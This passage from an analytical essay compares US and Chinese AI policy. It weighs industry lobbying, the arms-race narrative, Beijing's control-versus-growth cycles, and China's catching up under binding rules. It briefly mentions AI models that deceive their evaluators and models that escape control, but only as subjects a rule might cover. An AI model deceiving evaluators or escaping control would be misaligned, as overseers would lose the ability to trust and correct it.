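- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and in every policy proposal.
- A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI.

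The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. If that is the main reason for American policy, rivalry is only an excuse for a policy driven by profit. Trump's later policy also looks a lot like what the companies had asked for. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, as Abiri notes, and OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the government.

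But similar aims don't prove influence, and the companies disagree with each other. Anthropic says competition with China is a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia says it is a reason to sell more chips. The companies were also split over the draft order on model reviews that Trump called off in May 2026, so the influence of the industry as a whole cannot explain that decision, although the influence of particular executives might.

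Lobbying and rivalry also work together. Samm Sacks told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Invoking China works only because officials already worry about it. Neither cause explains everything, since Trump also revoked orders on diversity and the climate, where a race with China was not the issue. A general dislike of regulation probably accounts for part of the American gap, and might well have done so even if China had no AI industry.

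### Control and growth in Beijing

The best alternative explanation for China's behaviour has as much to do with its economy as with the United States. In a July 2025 history for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy alternates between prioritising control and prioritising growth. They say Beijing tightens controls when it feels technologically strong and the economy is healthy, and loosens them when it feels weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

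| Period | How Beijing saw its technology | Economy | Policy on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI; general AI law delayed |
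| Since early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek's success | Weak | Labelling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek, but also a push for adoption |

The third period shows how a safety rule can become weaker without anyone renouncing it. After the internet regulator published its strict draft in April 2023, Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, and Baidu quietly lobbied for similar ones. The economic planning agency gained influence over AI policy and promoted a system for checking how new regulations would affect the economy. The final rules reflected many of the critics' suggestions. Like American companies, Chinese companies can therefore weaken a rule, but they do it out of public view.

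The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only four periods, and Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries between them in hindsight. Technological confidence and economic growth also mostly rose and fell together until 2025, so it is hard to tell which matters more. The difference is important here because Beijing's confidence depends partly on how it compares with the United States, whereas youth unemployment would worry the Party even if America had no AI companies.

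Events since the paper came out don't fully fit its explanation. American companies regained some of their lead, which should have led Beijing to regulate less strictly if it noticed and felt weaker. Instead, it restricted companion chatbots in July 2026 and began drafting a mandatory standard on agents. Chinese leaders may still have felt confident, or they may have acted out of concern about the risks themselves.

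The pattern explains the timing of Beijing's tighter rules better than their content. During the crackdown, "control" mostly meant control over information and companies, so a return to control would not necessarily produce a rule on models that deceive their evaluators. The two researchers also suggest a reason for the recent easing that is unrelated to competition. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan threatens the Party less than a viral post would.

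Rivalry seems to contribute to both gaps, but not equally. Officials in Washington cite it as their reason, though lobbying and a dislike of regulation also contribute. In Beijing, rivalry is part of a wider concern with growth and self-reliance, and the priority given to political control better explains why China's binding rules leave out loss of control over AI.

### What Chinese success under regulation shows

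If a country can adopt safety rules without falling far behind, rivalry is a poor excuse for both governments. In his June 2026 article, written the day after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Sheehan pointed out that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years when it had the most burdensome AI regulations in the world.

This is a good answer to the common American claim that China would not restrict its AI companies as Biden had. DeepSeek developed under binding Chinese rules that demanded far more of companies than Biden's order did. Yet in January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's new model proved Trump right to revoke the order. He complained that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and said it "obviously" would not.

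Sheehan thinks that money, talent and computing power matter much more than policy, and he does not claim that regulation helped China catch up. He acknowledges that the rules burdened companies at first. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Regulators reduced the burden by issuing narrow rules quickly, leaving details to technical standards and learning from frequent meetings with companies.

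His evidence disproves the claim that a country with binding AI rules must fall behind. It cannot show that the rules didn't slow China down, because nobody knows how fast China would have moved without them. If Chinese developers gained ten months on their rivals while the rules delayed them by three, they would have gained thirteen without the rules. Companies that left the field are also easy to overlook, because they have no successful models.

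The Chinese rules also apply mainly to public releases and exempt research. A limit on the pace of training, which Amodei's proposal might lead to, would affect a company's progress much more directly. China's experience is therefore little guide to how much slowing down would hold developers back, but it is much more relevant to lighter measures, such as a duty to report dangerous test results or escaped models. These would burden developers less than the Chinese approval process, which did not stop China from catching up. A government that refuses even these measures because of the race is probably overestimating the burden.

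### Unequal positions

The two governments would face different choices even if they had the same fears. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China in 2025, according to Abiri. It could give up some of its lead for safety and still be ahead. For China, a rule that slowed its developers would widen the gap, and an agreement to slow down together might make the gap permanent. The same measure would therefore be a greater sacrifice for China, which makes American refusals harder to excuse on grounds of rivalry.

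Americans can also publicly object to what their government does. Wang lists the groups that put pressure on American policy, from digital rights organisations and unions to parents who sue chatbot companies. In China, the authorities have dismantled most of the organisations that could do this. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a proposed national digital identity would greatly expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People can still complain about fraud or lost jobs, and the government sometimes responds, but it decides when and how.

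In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The Chinese figure partly reflects what people have been able to read, because the government censors some critical articles about AI, though many Chinese people probably do like it. The censorship also means that Chinese leaders face little organised pressure to close the gap between their words and their practice, while American leaders face pressure from both sides.

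Both governments can reverse their policies, but an American president does so openly, whereas China's leaders can quietly drop a plan by leaving it off the next list, as they did with the general AI law. American policy is therefore easier to follow but may change with the next president. Chinese policy may last longer, but outsiders get less warning of a change.

Such reversals matter if restraint depends on trust. Suppose Chinese officials see a 70% chance that the current American president will restrain his developers and, if he does, a 60% chance that his successor will keep the restraint in place. The chance that American restraint lasts is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, which is below the one-half needed in the second version of the race. Beijing would therefore race even though it thought the current president would probably restrain his developers.
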